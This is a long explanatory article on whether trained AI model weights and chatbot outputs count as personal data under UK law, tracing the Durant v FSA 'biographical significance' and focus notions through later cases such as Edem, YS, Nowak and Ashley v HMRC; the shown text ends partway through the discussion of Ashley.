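# Whether AI model weights and outputs are personal data under the Durant "biographical significance" test

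## Personal data, model weights and the question between them

Data protection law in the United Kingdom governs the use of personal data, which is, roughly, information about identifiable living people. People have long disagreed about how closely the information must relate to the person. The best-known English answer comes from *Durant v Financial Services Authority*, a 2003 judgment in which the Court of Appeal held that information is a person's personal data only if it is about them in a way that affects their privacy. To help decide this, the court suggested two considerations, one of which was whether the information is biographical in a significant sense. Trained AI models now raise the same question about the file of numbers that makes up a model and the text it produces.

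Suppose a developer holds a file of model weights, several billion numbers long, and uses it to run a chat service. A user types in the name of Helen Marsh (an invented name), a woman he has never met, and the service replies, correctly, that she is a dental nurse living in Kettering. Anyone who opened the file would find only numbers, with no mention of her name, town or job. The question is whether the file, the answer, both or neither is her personal data.

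This matters because the law's duties and rights apply only to personal data. A person or body that decides why and how to process personal data, called the controller, needs a lawful basis, must keep the data accurate and secure, and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. The people concerned can demand a copy, and in some circumstances correction or erasure. If only the answer is Helen Marsh's personal data, these rules apply when the service produces it, but they give her no protection against anyone copying, selling or publishing the file. If the file is also her personal data, the rules apply even to storing it.

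### The definition and its four elements

Article 4(1) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", whom it calls the data subject. A person is identifiable if they can be identified directly or indirectly, for instance by a name, an identification number, location data or an online identifier, or by factors specific to their physical, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity. The British version of the regulation is called the UK GDPR.

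In the High Court's *Michael Ashley v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Mrs Justice Heather Williams split the definition of personal data into four elements: "any information", "relating to", "identified or identifiable" and "natural person". Information must meet all four to be personal data. Ashley, the founder of Sports Direct, wanted to see what the tax authority held about him from an enquiry into his sale of 32 properties. Both sides accepted that the material was information, that Ashley was a natural person, and that he was identifiable from any material that related to him. They disputed only the "relating to" element.

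The phrase "any information" excludes almost nothing. In *Nowak*, a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the phrase covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, and that the information need not be sensitive or private. Format makes no difference either, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025). A JPEG photograph or an MP3 recording is personal data if someone can identify a person from it, even though nobody can read the encoded file by eye. So the developer cannot rule out personal data at this first step just by pointing out that the model's weights are all numbers.

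"Natural person" means a human being rather than a company, and the UK legislation limits the term to living people. So a model that can output facts about Napoleon's life raises no data protection question about him.

The other two elements matter most, and people often confuse them. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the controller or anybody else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a set of browsing histories without names, which can still reveal who the users are once somebody combines it with IP addresses or with patterns in the sites visited. Information "relates to" people only if it does more than identify them. It "must concern them in some way", according to *Personal data*, a guidance page from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

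A detailed medical history stripped of every name and date is plainly about somebody, and the only doubt is whether anyone could work out whom. When a memo on a bank's record-keeping names the customer whose complaint prompted it, the customer's identity is clear, but most of the memo is about the bank. The memo is close to the situation in *Durant*, where the Court of Appeal interpreted "relating to" but gave no test for deciding whether a person is identifiable. The same court later accepted in *Ittihadieh v 5-11 Cheyne Gardens* (2017) that "relating to" and identifiability are separate limbs of the definition of personal data.

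### From the 1995 Directive to the 2025 Act

*Durant* is thirteen years older than the GDPR and concerned an earlier statute, so its place in current law depends on how much of the statutory wording has survived. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive (95/46/EC) already defined personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Parliament implemented the directive in the Data Protection Act 1998 but used its own wording, defining personal data as "data which relates to a living individual who can be identified" from the data, or from the data together with other information that the controller had or was likely to get. The Act's definition also expressly included opinions about the individual and indications of anyone's intentions towards them.

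The GDPR took over on 25 May 2018, the same day the Data Protection Act 2018 came into force. The Act's definition differs slightly, using "living individual" instead of "natural person", but counsel in *Ashley* did not suggest that the difference mattered. After the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, the regulation continued in modified form as the UK GDPR. Lawyers still cite *Durant* because the law has used nearly the same words, "relates to" or "relating to", to link information to a person since 1995. Neither the UK GDPR nor the 2018 Act retains the express mention of opinions and intentions.

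The latest reform, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, and its data protection provisions are now in force. It kept the wording of the definition of personal data but renumbered the article. Since 5 February 2026 the whole of the old Article 4 has been Article 4(1), so the definition is strictly point (1) of Article 4(1). The Act also added paragraphs on research, statistics and consent. One of them limits "statistical purposes" to processing whose result is "aggregate data that is not personal data", a phrase that relies on the existing definition.

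An earlier bill, the abandoned Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, would have changed the definition of personal data. *Out with the old and in with the new*, a note by the law firm BCLP on the bill that became the 2025 Act, lists this change among the parts that the new government did not bring back. The
 proposal concerned when a person is identifiable "by reasonable means", which is a different element of the definition from the one in *Durant*.

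### What weights are, and how a prompt becomes an output

A language model is a very long calculation with a fixed layout. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The calculation then multiplies and adds in many successive layers to produce a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the calculation multiplies by and adds. Two models with the same layout can behave quite differently, entirely because their weights have different values. GPT-J 6B, an openly available model that is small by current standards, has about six billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about twelve gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

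Before training the weights are close to random and the model produces gibberish. Training consists of a prediction exercise repeated an enormous number of times:

1. The training software feeds the model the beginning of a passage from a large collection of text, much of it copied from the web.
2. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The software looks up the token that really came next and computes an error from the probability, p, that the model had given it. The usual formula is −log p. If p was 0.5 the error is about 0.7; if p was 0.01 it is about 4.6; had the model been certain of the right token, it would be zero.
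4. Calculus shows, for each weight, which direction of change would have made the error smaller, and the software moves every weight a tiny step that way.

Suppose the collection includes a dental practice's staff page with the line "Helen Marsh, dental nurse". When training reaches that line, the software adjusts the weights so that "dental" becomes slightly more probable after "Helen Marsh,". The same adjustment slightly alters how the model handles other names and jobs, and later passages change the same weights again. Nobody copies the page into the file, which ends up containing the accumulated result of all the adjustments. Whether that result retains anything particular to Helen Marsh is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between models and between people.

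After training, the developer can use the model without changing its weights. The text a user enters is the prompt. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The tokens added this way form the output. The software usually picks with some randomness among the likelier tokens, so two users who enter the same prompt can get different answers.

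Nolte and colleagues show a single step of this with GPT-J 6B. Given the words "The last name of the president of the USA is", the model continued with "Trump". They chose a president to avoid exposing the personal data of somebody less known, and they argue that the point holds for anyone. The file has no entry for the surname that a person could look up. They say a model stores training data across overlapping and interconnected parameters, which makes it hard to access the data directly or even prove that it is there.

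Commercial chatbots make it harder to tell where an answer came from. Their developers train them further on sample conversations and graded answers, and many of the products search the web and add what they find to the prompt before the model replies. The sentence about the dental nurse from Kettering might therefore come entirely from the weights, repeat a web page fetched a second earlier, or be a guess that happened to be right. This is a good reason to consider the weights and the output separately. An output can be about Helen Marsh even if the weights contain nothing about her, and the weights can also contain information about her that no user ever prompts the model to produce.

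When the weights do hold such information, this is called memorisation, meaning that the model has retained specific training material beyond the general patterns it has learned. For example, a model that follows "Helen Marsh" with her occupation and her town, when the prompt does not supply them, has memorised something about her, whereas a model that follows "dental" with "nurse" has learned a pattern of English.

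### Who decides, and what they have decided so far

The ICO is usually the first body to take a view. It issues guidance, handles complaints and enforces the law. Under the 2025 Act its functions pass to a new Information Commission, led by a board. *Data, privacy and cyber in July 2026* (Allnutt, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Commission's first seven non-executive directors had been named. The regulator's guidance does not bind the courts, but they do consider it. In *Edem v The Information Commissioner* (2014) the Court of Appeal endorsed the ICO's technical guidance on what counts as personal data.

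*Edem*, a dispute over whether the names of three officials were personal data, also shows the usual route of appeal, from the First-tier Tribunal to the Upper Tribunal and then to the Court of Appeal. A case can also be returned to a lower tribunal. In February 2026, appeal judges sided with the regulator on when data is personal, in its dispute with the electronics retailer Currys, and sent the case back down (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK privacy watchdog scores appeal win in data security dispute with Currys*).

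The other route is to go directly to court, as Ashley did when he sued the tax authority over his request. A court that finds a breach can order the controller to comply. EU case law is still relevant on this route. The parties in *Ashley* agreed that Court of Justice judgments from before the end of 2020 bind the High Court, but not the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court, and that English judges may have regard to later ones.

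As of early December 2026, no UK court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are personal data. The nearest decision is a copyright case in which Getty Images, the photograph agency, argued among other things that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy of its pictures. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in November 2025. She wrote that training on copyright works alters the weights, but that at the end of the process "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Getty was due to challenge the result in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

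A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* notes that this finding may collide with the question data protection regulators are considering, and that there is "no wide consensus as to what model weights represent". The ruling probably doesn't help either side of the data protection argument much, because it concerned one image model and whether the file was a copy of particular works. A model can retain a fact about a person without retaining any sentence or picture with it, so a file could be free of infringing copies and still contain information relating to Helen Marsh.

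Other bodies have not settled the matter. Allnutt and colleagues note that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement on liability for AI harms left data protection out of its scope. Jameson reports in *Mind the gap* that on 8 October the regulator set out what it expects of generative AI developers on subjects such as transparency, lawful basis and people's rights. From 15 July to 9 September, the UK Government sought views through *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), which asked whether the framework's definitions are likely to remain fit for purpose and how clearly organisations can tell personal data from anonymous data. The government has since changed, and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* considers it unclear whether the new one, under Andy Burnham, will continue the work.

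## How the Durant test works

### The dispute and the four files

Michael Durant, the appellant in *Durant v Financial Services Authority* (Court of Appeal, 2003), had been a customer of Barclays Bank. Barclays sued him for £120,000, the amount of a loan he said he had never received, and won in 1993. He believed he was the victim of a fraud, according to *Watchdog updates data protection guidance*, a 2006 report from Out-Law, a law firm's news service, and he spent the following years looking for documents that might let him reopen the case. In the summer of 2000 he turned to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the single regulator for the financial sector. The FSA investigated his complaint about the bank but closed the case in March 2001 without telling him the outcome, because banking law required it to keep such information confidential.

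In September and October 2001 Durant tried another route. He made two requests for his personal data under section 7 of the Data Protection Act 1998. The FSA sent him copies of what it held on computer, with some names and passages blacked out, but it released nothing from its paper files. There were four kinds:

- a two-volume file on the systems and controls that Barclays had to maintain, in date order, which included a few documents about part of Durant's complaint;
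- a file of customers' complaints about Barclays, divided alphabetically by complainant, with one divider marked "Mr. Durant";
- an investigations file organised by issue or case, with a sub-file bearing his name;
- a sheaf of papers in an unmarked plastic folder, about his complaint that the FSA would not tell him the outcome.

The FSA gave two reasons for refusing. First, the information did not relate to Durant in the sense the Act required, so it was not his personal data. Second, the Act covered paper records only if they formed part of a "relevant filing system", and these did not. The court agreed with both. Lord Justice Auld (Auld LJ), who wrote the leading judgment, held that paper files qualify only if an employee can find specific information about a person roughly as easily as on a computer. Papers filed by date under a person's name do not qualify, because someone has to leaf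 through them. The second reason did not apply to information held on a computer, so only the first matters for computer files.

The parties and the county court judge had paid little attention to that first reason. In Out-Law's *UK’s Data Protection Act might not meet European Union standards* (2004), Chris Pounder, a data protection specialist at Masons, the firm that acted for Durant in the appeal, said the case reached the Court of Appeal on a different issue, a judge's discretion to refuse an order when a controller has broken the access rules. So the leading English authority on "relating to" came from an argument that both sides developed late.

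### Two readings of "relate to"

Nobody disputed that Durant could be identified. His barrister, Kirsten Houghton, argued for a very wide reading of the words "relate to". She said a person's data included anything that a search under their name retrieved, anything on file that bore their name, and anything from which a reader could discern a connection with them. On this reading, Durant's letters of complaint were his personal data because he had written them, and so were the documents that FSA staff produced in response. She answered the objection that this would create too much work for controllers by saying that the Act already contained a wide range of exemptions.

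Philip Sales, for the FSA, cited two meanings of "relate to" from the *Shorter Oxford English Dictionary*, "have reference to, concern" and "have some connection with". He argued for the first, narrower meaning, which implies a more or less direct connection with the individual. Suppose a patient complains about the broken lift at Helen Marsh's dental practice and mentions that she was on duty that day. The complaint is her personal data on Houghton's reading, because it names her and connects her with the events, but not on Sales's, because it concerns the lift.

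### From the purpose of access to the two notions

Auld LJ explained in paragraphs 26 to 31 of the judgment why he preferred the narrower meaning. He began by noting that the Act entitled people who made a request to information about themselves in an intelligible form, but not to documents as such, although a controller might find it convenient to copy a document and black out the rest. A single page can therefore contain some of a person's personal data along with a good deal of other information.

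He thought the right exists so that people can check whether a controller's handling of their data unlawfully infringes their privacy and, if so, use the Act's remedies. He did not regard it as "an automatic key to any information" about matters that named or involved them, or as a way of obtaining discovery, the procedure by which a party to litigation gets relevant documents from someone else. In practice, he thought, it is likely in most cases that only information that names a person or refers to them directly will qualify as personal data.

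He concluded from this purpose, in paragraph 28, that information is not personal data merely because it mentions someone or because a search for their name retrieves the document. He placed mentions along "a continuum of relevance or proximity", and one counts as personal data only if it is close enough to the person, and not just to a transaction or matter they were involved in. Helen Marsh's staff appraisal would be at the near end of that continuum, while the minutes of a meeting about the lift that mention her only as an attendee would be towards the far end.

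Auld LJ offered two notions that "may be of assistance" in deciding whether information is personal data. The first is whether it is "biographical in a significant sense", meaning that it does more than record the person's involvement in something that has no personal connotations and could not be said to compromise their privacy. The second is focus. The information should centre on the person, rather than on somebody else they dealt with or "some transaction or event in which he may have figured". His example of information that fails came from the case before him, where the information concerned an investigation that Durant had instigated into somebody else's conduct. In short, he wrote, personal data is "information that affects his privacy", whether in family life or in a business or professional capacity.

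Auld LJ did not say whether information must satisfy both notions, and readers disagree. 5RB, the barristers' chambers that later represented Durant, describes the ruling in its note *Data Protection appeal refused leave* as covering information that is sufficiently biographical *or* has the person as its focus. David Lindsay's article *Misunderstanding 'personal information'*, written at the University of Melbourne soon after the ruling, treats both as required. The looser reading seems better. Auld LJ offered the notions only as aids, and he cited with approval *Lindqvist*, a Court of Justice decision from the previous month, as an example of personal data that included a telephone number. A telephone number contains almost no biographical information, but it does have the person who uses it as its focus.

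The first notion is also somewhat circular. It is meant to help decide whether recording an event affects a person's privacy, but deciding whether the event has "personal connotations" already requires a view on that.

Auld LJ supported the narrow reading by noting that the 1998 definition expressly mentions opinions and intentions. He reasoned that if "relate to" covered every connection with a person, it would already cover opinions about them, and Parliament would not have needed to mention opinions separately. He added that the Act's special rules for sensitive data, such as health data, also suggested that the data should focus on the person.

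The argument about opinions is fairly weak. An opinion about Durant has him as its focus, so it would pass the narrow test too, and the extra words would be just as unnecessary under that test. Parliament may have added them to remove doubt. The current definition no longer contains these words, so it can't support the same inference.

Auld LJ held that Durant did not "get to first base" because most of what he wanted was information about his complaints and the two bodies he had complained about. The FSA's investigation had started with him, but that did not "without more" make the information it produced his personal data. Auld LJ regarded the claim as an attempt to use the Act as a "proxy for third party discovery".

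The other two judges agreed, and Lord Justice Buxton added a few paragraphs. He said much of Durant's argument addressed whether the information identified him and ignored the separate requirement that it relate to him. Buxton thought the two notions would give "a clear guide in borderline cases", but he did not consider this case borderline. In his view, the letters and the investigation related to the complaint and not to Durant, on the ordinary meaning of the words. The purpose of the legislation supported this reading, since access to the material could do nothing to protect Durant's privacy. On this approach, the notions have a smaller role than many summaries of *Durant* suggest, because a judge needs them only when the ordinary meaning is unclear. Later courts have narrowed that role further.

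### A complaint letter, a note and a list of staff

One example of how the test applies is a customer's letter to the regulator complaining about a bank. Buxton LJ said that Durant's letters did not relate to him, even though he had written them.

Such a letter can still contain personal data. Suppose the customer writes that the bank's demand made him ill and that he has since moved in with his sister. Those sentences are biographical and about him. The right attaches to information rather than documents, so on Auld LJ's reasoning the regulator would have to supply them, even if it could withhold the paragraphs on the bank's record-keeping. The court never tested Durant's own letters this way. Auld LJ said the judges had not felt it necessary to inspect the documents in any detail. The county court judge, who had inspected them, did find personal data in one letter from the FSA to Barclays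 and ordered the FSA to release a redacted copy.

The second document is an internal note that reads "the complainant is unreliable". Buxton LJ said the Act would apply if, during the investigation, the FSA expressed an opinion about Durant personally rather than about his complaint. "Unreliable" is an opinion about the complainant, whereas "the complaint has no merit" would be an opinion about the complaint. The note therefore focuses on him and does far more than record his involvement in something. The Act also listed a person's "reliability" among its examples of matters relating to them, in a provision on automated decisions.

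A note that "his recollection of the loan is mistaken" is harder to classify. It assesses a piece of evidence, but it also gives some information about the person who provided that evidence. Buxton LJ seems to have expected the notions to help in cases like this, although people applying them could reasonably reach different answers.

The third document is a list of the FSA staff who handled the file. Durant wanted their names, and the court refused. Auld LJ held that the identities of these staff could not, in the circumstances, be Durant's personal data. Buxton LJ said that this information had "nothing whatsoever to do with Mr. Durant's privacy". The names may still be the staff's own personal data. Counsel's case note *Edem v Information Commissioner and another* reports that the Court of Appeal later held that the names of three FSA officials were the officials' personal data, and that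 the tribunal had been wrong to apply the *Durant* notions to them.

A colleague's name can also become part of the complainant's own data if it is closely connected with information about him. If the note records that a named manager considers him unreliable, the source of the opinion may matter to him because he might need to correct a damaging error. While preparing for the appeal, the FSA accepted that a few of the names it had blacked out were part of Durant's personal data and decided that it could reasonably disclose them. The Act required the controller to weigh both people's interests before releasing a name that formed part of someone's data in this way, a question that does not arise for a bare list of staff.

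### Criticism, a defence and the House of Lords

The ruling surprised specialists, because most academics had expected any dispute to be about whether a person was "identified", according to Edwards (2004) in *Taking the “Personal” Out of Personal Data*. The Information Commissioner quickly rewrote his guidance. One of his examples, reported in the newsletter E-TIPS, was a structural survey of a house, which does not relate to an individual because it focuses on the property.

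The revised guidance had its largest effect on surveillance cameras. Under it, a shopkeeper with a basic camera system might fall outside the Act if he never steered the cameras to follow people, never used the pictures to monitor staff, and gave recordings only to a law enforcement body such as the police. This exemption could apply even if the people in the pictures were recognisable. Edwards objected that the law now depended on what the operator was trying to do rather than on the privacy of the person filmed. She imagined a celebrity caught looking dishevelled by London's congestion charge cameras, which exist to read number plates. The picture might become personal data once somebody offered it to a newspaper, but until then the operator might have no duty to collect it fairly, keep it secure or delete it within a reasonable time.

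Her example shows a difficulty in Auld LJ's reasoning. He derived the meaning of "personal data" mainly from the purpose of the right to see one's own information, but the same definition determines whether every other duty in the Act applies. Someone could think that Durant should not have been able to read the regulator's file on Barclays and still want the regulator to keep any information about him in it secure.

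Lindsay objected to the whole approach because he thought the definition exists to separate identifying information from anonymous information. In his view, sorting identifying information by how private it is misunderstands data protection law, which is based on the assumption that processing any of it can threaten privacy. He traced this assumption to the right to "informational self-determination", which Germany's Constitutional Court recognised in a 1983 case about the census. He thought limits on access should come from the exceptions instead. Australian law, for example, let an organisation refuse a person's request for information about a legal dispute between them if the court's disclosure rules would not have made it available. The British Act had no such exception, and Lindsay thought the judges had strained the definition to make up for it.

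He is persuasive about exceptions, because an exception for litigation would have dealt with requests like Durant's without removing anything from the Act's protection. His reading of "relating to" is less persuasive, because the phrase adds nothing to the definition if information relates to everyone it identifies, and Buxton LJ was surely right that the phrase imposes some limit.

Pounder's criticism was more practical. In Pinsent Masons' *Data protection case goes to the House of Lords* (2005), he described a customer who complains to a company about the servicing of a washing machine. The customer could not use the right of access to check whether the company had recorded the complaint accurately, because the washing machine would be the focus of most of the record. He had earlier called the court's reasoning "faulty" and said that one of its reasons contradicted what ministers had told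 Parliament. He conceded that the arguments on the definition were not clear-cut, and objected mainly to the wide discretion the judges had claimed to refuse access.

The best defence of the ruling rests on its facts. Edwards criticised the ruling but called it "a very understandable decision" on those facts. The FSA could investigate banks effectively only if it could keep what they told it confidential. Durant had already lost in court and wanted another chance against Barclays. In effect he was asking for freedom of information, a right not yet in force, rather than protection of his privacy. Employers were relieved. In Personnel Today's *Landmark ruling limits access to personal data*, an adviser at the personnel managers' institute said the ruling would restrict employees' ability to "go fishing" for material to use in litigation.

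The result in Durant is easier to defend than the court's method. Buxton LJ's argument from ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case, so the court did not need to confine personal data to information that affects privacy.

In July 2004, *European Voice* reported that Frits Bolkestein, the European commissioner for the internal market, had written to the United Kingdom about failings in how it applied the 1995 Directive (Chapman, 2004). This was a letter of formal notice, the first step towards suing a member state. Its text stayed secret, and people generally assumed that *Durant*'s narrow definition was among the complaints. Hart (2007) wrote in *Defining issues* that this "was understood to be" one of five areas of concern. Out-Law's *Europe claims UK botched one third of Data Protection Directive* (2007) established that the dispute was much wider, with Commission objections under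 11 of the Directive's 34 articles.

The Commission finally released a summary in 2011, after the European Ombudsman intervened. The passage on *Durant*, quoted in Out-Law's *First details of Commission data protection action against UK are revealed*, criticises the court's interpretation of "filing system" and does not mention the two notions. The British government later released more detail, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Understanding the legal problems with DPA*, the Commission also considered the definition of personal data too narrow. The letter is therefore some evidence against *Durant*'s reading of "relate to", but weaker than commentators at the time supposed.

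In January 2005, Baroness Ashton told the House of Lords, in a written answer published by the UK Parliament, that the ruling cast no doubt on the Act and that the Act's definition "can, and should, be applied consistently with the definition in the directive". That October, Pinsent Masons' *Durant ends his data protection battle* reported her department's position that people were misinterpreting the judgment.

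Durant tried to take the case to the House of Lords, then the highest court. He had missed the deadline and had no legal aid, and in October 2005 he withdrew his petition because he feared the costs would bankrupt him. But the settlement was never completed, and Out-Law's *Durant in the House of Lords after all* reported that the Lords would hear him on 29 November. Freedom of information legislation had extended the access right to public authorities' unstructured paper files in January 2005, so he now had to win only on the meaning of personal data.

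Lords Bingham, Carswell and Brown refused Durant permission to appeal. He had missed the deadline, which was reason enough to refuse, but 5RB reports that they also saw no prospect of the judgment being overturned. Durant petitioned the European Court of Human Rights, and the Information Commissioner updated his guidance again. Out-Law reported that organisations unsure whether information related to someone were now to consider whether it was "capable of having an adverse impact" on that person. Auld LJ had required only that information affect a person's privacy, and had not said that the effect must be adverse.

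## What later cases have left of the test

After the House of Lords refused to hear Durant's appeal, the Court of Appeal's ruling remained the leading English authority on "relating to", and no court has overruled it. But regulators adopted a wider test in 2007, the Court of Justice of the European Union did the same in 2017, and in January 2025 the High Court held in *Ashley* that *Durant* does not bind it when it applies the UK GDPR. *Durant*'s two notions can still help show that information relates to someone, but information that satisfies neither can also be personal data.

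### Content, purpose or result

In 2007 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national data protection regulators, published *Opinion 4/2007* on the concept of personal data. The opinion did not bind the courts, but the High Court quoted it at length in *Ashley*. The Working Party began with the idea that information relates to people when it is about them. It then gave three ways in which information can relate to a person, any one of which is enough:

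- the content is about that person, as Helen Marsh's staff appraisal would be;
- the purpose concerns that person, because somebody uses the information, or is likely to use it, to evaluate them, treat them in a certain way or influence their status or behaviour;
- the result concerns that person, because using the information is likely to affect their rights and interests. The effect need not be a major one. It is enough that someone may treat them differently from other people.

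The Working Party's example was the value of a house. If an analyst uses the figure only to show how expensive a district is, it is information about the house. If a tax office uses the same figure to work out what the owner owes, the Working Party thought it "indisputable" that the figure is personal data. The two notions in *Durant* count against treating it as personal data, because a valuation contains nothing biographical and its focus is a building. The ICO's first guidance after *Durant* had said that a structural survey has the same focus.

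The ICO then revised its guidance towards the wider view. Personnel Today reported that employers had been resisting requests for "everything about me" when the employee was not the focus of the data. Under the revised guidance, employees could expect to see more, though still not every document that named them.

Some tribunals continued to treat biographical significance and focus as conditions that information had to meet. *Update on recent Tribunal decisions part 3*, a post on Panopticon, a blog by barristers at 11KBW, describes a 2012 case involving Dyfed Powys Police Authority. A committee had turned down a candidate after a representative of the police inspectorate heavily criticised the candidate. Committee members complained about the representative, and the candidate asked for the correspondence. The regulator argued that the letters were the candidate's personal data. The tribunal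 disagreed because it found that the letters were neither biographically significant nor focused on the candidate. Under the Working Party's test, at least some of the letters would probably have been personal data, because they concerned criticism that had led to the candidate's rejection.

In *Kelway* (2013), the High Court judge Anthony Thornton QC tried to combine the approaches. SCL's *Is it Something Personal?* (2014) reports that Dr Kelway had accused a district judge of arranging for someone to tamper with a tape of court proceedings, and wanted information from the district judge's statement to Northumbria Police. Thornton said that in most cases an organisation need only compare its information with the definition in the Act. In a difficult case it should apply *Durant* first, then the Working Party's test together with the ICO's guidance, and finally check the provisional answer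 against the Act. He said *Durant* "did not, and was not intended to, provide a definitive guide".

Out-Law's *Meaning of personal data should not be derived solely from Durant case* quotes Kathryn Wynn of Pinsent Masons, who counted 19 questions in Judge Thornton's guidelines in *Kelway*. She thought organisations would do better to treat information as personal data when in doubt and handle it properly. Panopticon called the approach "rather complicated" and wondered whether anyone would take it up. Few seem to have done so, and the judge in *Ashley* did not include *Kelway* in her review of the case law. Thornton was right, though, that all these tests are only guidance on applying the words of the statute.

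### Names, legal analysis and exam scripts

In *Edem* (2014) the Court of Appeal itself limited the two notions from *Durant*. Mr Edem had complained to the FSA about its regulation of a company and then asked for information about himself and his complaints. Panopticon's *What's in a name?* (2014) explains that the dispute came down to the names of three junior employees who had worked on the complaints and had no public-facing roles. The First-tier Tribunal applied the two notions, decided that the names were not the employees' personal data and ordered the FSA to disclose them. The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reversal.

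A name together with a job is plainly information about the person who has it. Yet a junior official's name on a file seems to fail both notions, because handling the file reveals almost nothing about the official's life and the file is about something else. Lord Justice Moses said that Auld LJ had used them to explain why documents mentioning Durant were not Durant's personal data, and that the notions were irrelevant to the narrower question of whether a name is personal data.

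In *Edem v The Information Commissioner and Another*, the court quoted and endorsed ICO technical guidance under which biographical significance matters only when information is neither "obviously about" someone nor clearly linked to them. This reduced biographical significance, the first of the two notions in *Durant*, to a fallback for doubtful cases, as Buxton LJ had described both notions in 2003.

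Five months after *Edem*, the Court of Justice reached a result much closer to *Durant*. In *YS*, three applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for copies of the "minute", an internal document in which a case officer recorded the applicant's details and assessed the application under the relevant law. The court held that the details, such as name, date of birth, ethnicity and religion, were personal data. The legal analysis could contain personal data but was not itself personal data, and was at most information about how the authority had interpreted the law and applied it to the applicant.

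The Advocate General, who advises the court before it decides, accepted that "obese" can be data about a person just as a weight in kilos can. She thought the reasoning behind that conclusion was not a fact about the person, and that the same was true of legal analysis. The court also relied on the purpose of access. An applicant can check a date of birth and have it corrected, but cannot do this with a legal analysis, so access to the analysis would really be access to administrative documents. Auld LJ had said something similar when he refused to let the Act serve as a substitute for discovery.

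In *Ittihadieh* (2017), a case about subject access requests under the 1998 Act, Lord Justice Lewison said *Durant* corresponded closely with the Advocate General's view that personal data does not include everything that contains facts about a person. He also saw no conflict between *Durant* and *Edem*, because Mr Edem wanted the names of officials, whereas Mr Durant wanted the whole of every document that mentioned him. The court itself had to decide only a small point about personal data, and held that information does not stop being personal data merely because the person concerned supplied it.

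In early 2017 *Durant* still looked fairly secure. That December the Court of Justice decided *Nowak*. A trainee accountant had failed an exam, and the professional body refused to give him his script because it said the script was not his personal data. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. It said that information relates to a person where, "by reason of its content, purpose or effect", it is linked to them. The Working Party's test is the same except that it uses "result" instead of "effect", and the High Court saw no material difference between the two words.

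All three links were present in *Nowak*. The answers reflected the candidate's knowledge and competence, the body had collected them to judge whether he was fit to practise, and the result could affect his chance of entering the profession. The examiner's comments evaluated him and could have the same effects. Under *Durant*, a single answer about depreciation would have been hard to classify as personal data, since its subject is accounting and it records nothing about the candidate's life.

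*Nowak* also weakened one of the arguments in *YS*. Candidates have no right to correct their wrong answers after the exam, and it is hard to imagine one correcting an examiner's remarks. The court still thought access was useful, because candidates might want to check that the examining body was handling the script lawfully, or object to its keeping or sharing the script. It cited *YS* without disagreeing with it. The two cases are compatible if an assessment of a person is personal data and an explanation of the law is not, but a letter refusing a permit may well contain both in the same sentence.

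In *FF* (2023), the Court of Justice reaffirmed the *Nowak* test, this time under the GDPR. The case concerned a man who wanted copies of the information a credit information agency held on him.

English judges were already giving the *Durant* notions less weight. In *Aven v Orbis* (2020), three businessmen sued over a memorandum in the Steele dossier, a set of intelligence reports on possible links between Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. The defendant argued that Mr Justice Warby had to examine each sentence in isolation. He disagreed because the memorandum was a coherent narrative. He said the notions were meant to guide people facing a claim that everything in a document becomes personal data once it mentions someone, and were of "scant relevance" to the case before him.

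*Surrey Searches* (2024) was a harder case, because the information concerned buildings. Water companies held records, filed by address, of permissions to build over sewers and of flooding inside properties. Mr Justice Richard Smith decided that the flooding records were personal data and the building permissions were not. The permissions contained nothing meaningful about the lives of owners or occupiers, and nobody was likely to use them to make decisions about those people. The flooding records concerned a current risk that could disrupt people's homes and work and affect the property's sale, value and insurance. The remark about people's lives is close to Auld LJ's first notion, but the judge also considered how others would use the information.

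### Ashley v HMRC

The fullest modern account of "relating to" is in *Ashley*. Companies owned by Sports Direct had bought 32 properties from Ashley for £86.8 million. HMRC, the tax authority, decided the properties were worth only £60 million and that he owed about £13.6 million in tax on the benefit. In September 2022 Ashley made a subject access request to find out how HMRC had reached a conclusion he considered plainly wrong. HMRC dropped the claim the following month.

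Each side took an extreme position. Ashley's barrister, Anya Proops KC, argued that the enquiry's whole purpose was to determine what he owed, so all of HMRC's documents about it were his personal data. HMRC had released only what it considered "sufficiently proximate" to him, and its barrister, James Cornwell, relied on the *Durant* notions and *YS* to defend this. HMRC's compliance department had found personal data in 329 of more than 1,000 documents, and in many places it supplied only Ashley's name or initials.

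Mrs Justice Heather Williams rejected Ashley's argument first. The definition covers "information" relating to a person, so the court has to consider whether particular pieces of information relate to the person, not whether the overall exercise does. Under *Nowak*, too, "the information" must be linked to someone by its content, purpose or effect. None of the authorities supported treating everything in a file as personal data because of why the organisation had opened it.

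She then held that HMRC's approach was too narrow. She adopted the *Nowak* test, in which any one of the three links is enough, although in practice they often overlap and more than one makes the case stronger. She also explained what "linked" means:

- It has a broad meaning, but relevance to a person is a matter of degree, as Auld LJ had said. An indirect or tenuous link "at several removes" is unlikely to be enough.
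- Information that would not qualify alone may do so if it is closely bound up with other information that is the person's own data. The examiner's comments on Nowak's script are an example.
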